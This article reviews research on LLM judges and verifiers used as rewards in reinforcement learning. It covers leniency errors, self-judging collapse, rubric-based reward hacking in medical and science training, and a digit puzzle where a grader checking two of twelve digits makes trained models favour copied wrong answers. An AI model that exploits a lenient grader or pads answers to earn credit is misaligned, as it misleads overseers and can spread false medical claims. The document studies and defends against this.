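A judge might be more consistent with fewer scores to choose from. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on this by fitting Samejima's graded response model to the scores of seven model judges. Each judge rated the same texts or images under four versions of its instructions: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few words replaced by synonyms. Each version served as a test item.

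The analysis gives two main figures for consistency. The first is how much the spread of quality within each score varies between versions of the instructions, and it should be at most 0.10. The second is reliability, the share of variation in estimated quality that isn't estimation error, and it should be at least 0.7.

No judge met both standards on every criterion. When rating the fluency of summaries, GPT-4o had a variation of 0.06 and GPT-4o-mini had 0.60. Judges of images had reliabilities of 0.80 to 0.96, but their variation reached 1.32, so trivial edits to the instructions could change what a score meant. Their scores also barely correlated with human ratings, while the correlations for text were 0.2 to 0.5.

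Choi and colleagues compared scales of different lengths on three criteria for chatbot conversations. Averaged over seven judges and the three criteria, reliability was 0.80 for three-point scales and 0.93 for both five-point and seven-point scales. Sensitivity to the wording showed no clear trend as scale length changed.

This is a reason not to cut a five-point scale to three for the sake of consistency. But consistent five-point scores may still misplace near misses, since a judge that always preferred longer answers would also be consistent. The four versions of the instructions are also nearly the same item repeated, so the reliability estimates are probably too high, for the reason Andrich gave about dependent test items.

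### Which errors average out?

Independent errors on separate criteria partly cancel, as Bhattarai and colleagues argued. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) showed in *Soft-SVeRL* that when the reward is the share of K criteria that an answer meets, such errors add at most 1/(4K) to the reward's variance.

Dash and colleagues also measured the errors of GPT-OSS-20B on instructions that a program can check. With a single verdict on the whole answer, the judge accepted only 48% of the answers that met every instruction, and 34% of those that didn't. With a separate verdict on each instruction, it accepted 87% of the instructions that an answer had met and 28% of those it hadn't. Splitting the judgment made it much less likely to reject correct work, but it was still lenient. An answer that meets a share s of its criteria then gets an average reward of

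0.28 + 0.59 × s

Adding more criteria doesn't remove the 0.28 error from leniency. If the error is the same for every answer, it does no harm, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which includes it. Leniency is dangerous when it depends on the answer. For example, a judge might accept unmet criteria more often in long or confident answers. Those answers would then earn extra reward nearly every time they appeared, and training would make them more common. Random errors, by contrast, raise the reward of some rollouts and lower that of others, so over many groups they favor no particular kind of answer.

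Even independent grading errors can make a near miss outscore a perfect answer. An answer that misses one of K criteria scores 0.59/K lower on average than a perfect one. As K grows, that gap shrinks faster than the noise, which falls only with the square root of K. With five criteria and the error rates above, the near miss would outscore the perfect answer about 15% of the time and tie another 30%. With 20 criteria, it would score higher about 30% of the time. Adding criteria gives a better estimate of the share an answer meets but makes a single miss harder to detect.

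A model that grades itself can also become more lenient during training. Dash and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on its own verdicts, so each update changed how it judged answers as well as how it wrote them. Its score on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. They attribute this to the model learning to approve nearly every answer. With labeled examples, repeated votes and a penalty for yes votes on failed answers, the score rose to 77.0% in 100 steps. Training for 500 steps with a separate judge, GPT-OSS-120B, raised it to 85.0%.

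### Training against a lenient judge

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tracked a judge's errors through training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with a rubric, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judged the same answers by the same rubrics, but its verdicts were not used in training.

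Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check and calculated what share of them, weighted by points, all three panel members rejected. The table gives that share, along with each judge's errors on the untrained model's answers as a percentage of all its verdicts.

| Training judge | Questions | Wrongly credited before training | Wrongly refused before training | New credits the panel rejected |
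|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | 10.3% | 6.8% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | 4.4% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 4.8% | 3.2% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 2.4% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's scores improved much less and leveled off. On HealthBench, the model trained on medical questions under this judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as judge kept nearly all of its gain. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same growth in false credit under GPT-4o-mini, so a larger policy didn't solve the problem.

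The 39% at the first check makes GPT-4o-mini look worse than it is, because a verdict that has just changed from unmet to met is more likely than most to be a mistake. Part of the later rise could also come from real progress slowing down, since chance changes would then make up a larger share of the new credits. But chance changes go both ways, so they wouldn't keep raising the training reward.

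Mahmoud and colleagues used other models to sort all 53,447 false credits by cause:

- In 36%, the criterion required several things and the answer supplied only some of them.
- In 35%, the judge credited something the answer never stated, such as a claim it could infer from context or a missing reason.
- In 29%, the answer covered a related idea or the general topic instead of the specific point.

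In most of these, the answer nearly met a single criterion and got full marks for it. In the bicarbonate rubric, an example of the first kind would be an answer that recommends 150 mEq without saying over how many hours. The judge already had instructions to credit a criterion only if the answer met all of it, so firmer wording may not help much. Splitting the criterion in two might help, because separate verdicts were much more accurate in the measurements by Dash and colleagues, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, in nearly the same proportions.

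### What a better judge didn't repair

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers if the rubric leaves something out. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, a panel of three models judging by the rubric preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

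About 90% of the points in these rubrics were for including something, and less than 9% were for avoiding something or for being verifiably correct. After training, the model's medical answers were 2.8 times as long and contained more false claims. This is consistent with the model earning points by adding material, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't change the rubrics to test that.

The comparison without a rubric wasn't neutral, because the judges had instructions to pay special attention to false claims and to score conciseness separately. The same training improved scores on HealthBench's doctor-written rubrics, though most of their points are also for including something. Longer answers may suit some users, but a drop in factual correctness is hard to excuse in medical advice.

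With the stronger judge, overall quality in the rubric-free comparison fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 on medical questions, and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 on science questions.

In the instruction-following experiments by Dash and colleagues, the checklist also mattered more than a strong judge's remaining errors. After 200 steps with GPT-OSS-120B as judge, the model scored 84.0% with checklists written by another model and 86.6% with the true list of instructions. Replacing the judge with an exact program raised the second score only to 87.2%.

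### A grader that checks two digits out of twelve

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyze a grader that accepts every correct answer but also accepts some wrong ones. In their simplest example, a model chooses among a correct answer, an accepted error and a rejected answer. The logarithm of the ratio of accepted errors to correct answers then changes at a rate of

(1 − P(accepted)) × (P(accepted error) − P(correct))

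An error that the grader accepts gets the same reward as a correct answer. Training reinforces common answers more often, so whichever of the two is more common gains on the other. In a real network, the outcome also depends on what the answers have in common. A change to the weights that raises the probability of correct answers relative to rejected ones can raise the probability of accepted errors even more.

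A test of the theory used Qwen2-0.5B and a puzzle. The prompt gives six digits and a rule for replacing each with a pair of digits, so the answer has twelve digits. The grader checks only the last two. Each prompt also includes a hint that has the right last two digits but at least one mistake in the first ten. Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained on a mixture of correct solutions, copies of the hint, and correct solutions with the last digit changed.

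This grader ranks the wrong answers backwards. A solution that gets only the last of its twelve digits wrong scores 0, while a copied hint, which gets about seven digits right on average, mostly by luck, scores 1.

The table shows the results on new puzzles after 20 rounds of 16 answers each, averaged over five runs. The practice mixture was 30% correct solutions, 30% copied hints and 40% solutions with the wrong last digit.

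| | Correct | Accepted errors | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.5% | 39.1% | 30.5% |
| GRPO | 2.2% | 97.2% | 0.6% |
| With audits of all accepted answers | 97.2% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| With audits of a quarter of them | 95.2% | 4.4% | 0.5% |

Training with GRPO raised the share of answers the grader accepted from 69.5% to 99.4% and nearly eliminated correct answers. Wrong answers that the grader accepted were already more common than correct ones at the start, and the simple formula predicts that they will become dominant in that case. In simulations with simpler policies, correctness and reward rose together when these errors began as only 10% of accepted answers.

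Moya and colleagues prove that no alarm based on the training record alone is guaranteed to detect when a grader accepts wrong answers. Suppose every accepted answer is correct in one case and some are wrong in another, but the grader gives the same scores in both. Training then produces the same answers, scores and updates, so any such alarm goes off equally often in both cases.

The proof rules out a guarantee, but some warning signs can still work in practice. Mahmoud and colleagues found one by having the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measuring how much less probable those answers became without the rubric. In all four main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the training reward was still rising long after that peak. The measure relies on the rubric's text and the policy's existing understanding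 of it, so it can provide information that the judge's verdicts don't.

### Audits, stronger judges and hidden tests

An audit checks whether an accepted answer is correct. Moya and colleagues use the errors that audits find to estimate which parameter changes make accepted errors more likely, then push the model in the opposite direction. They first remove the part of this correction that would change the overall acceptance rate. Auditing a random quarter of the accepted answers kept most of the benefit and took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for auditing all of them. A simpler correction without the removal step learned more slowly but ended slightly higher, at 98.4% with full auditing and 96.1% with a quarter of the answers audited.

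These were easy conditions for audits. Every audit gave the right verdict, and the model had one main way of fooling the grader, so a few examples revealed it. Rare or varied errors would need more audits. Moya and colleagues also didn't compare their correction with the simplest alternative, giving zero to any answer an audit finds wrong.

Audits of accepted answers also miss correct answers that the grader rejected. The analysis assumes there are none, and Moya and colleagues point out that if there are some, accepted errors and total correctness could both fall. A developer who expects correct answers in unusual forms should also audit some low-scoring answers.

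A stronger model can do the checking if experts are too expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with medical experts using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights passes and fails equally. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3, GPT-OSS-120B 80.2 and the panel members 79.7 to 80.9. The four-point gap between the two training judges looks small compared with the difference in how training went, so average agreement with experts is a poor guide to how safely a judge can supply rewards. The panel members agreed with the experts only about as well as GPT-OSS-120B did, and they may share errors with the judges they were checking.

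Hidden tests for code prevent copying from the prompt, but if they determine the reward, training can still favor whatever passes them. The digit puzzle asked for all twelve digits, but the model learned from the reward alone that only two mattered. Developers can avoid this by keeping some tests out of the reward and using them only to decide when to stop training or what to fix. In the medical experiment, HealthBench was kept separate in this way, and its scores showed that the model trained with GPT-4o-mini was best at step 200.
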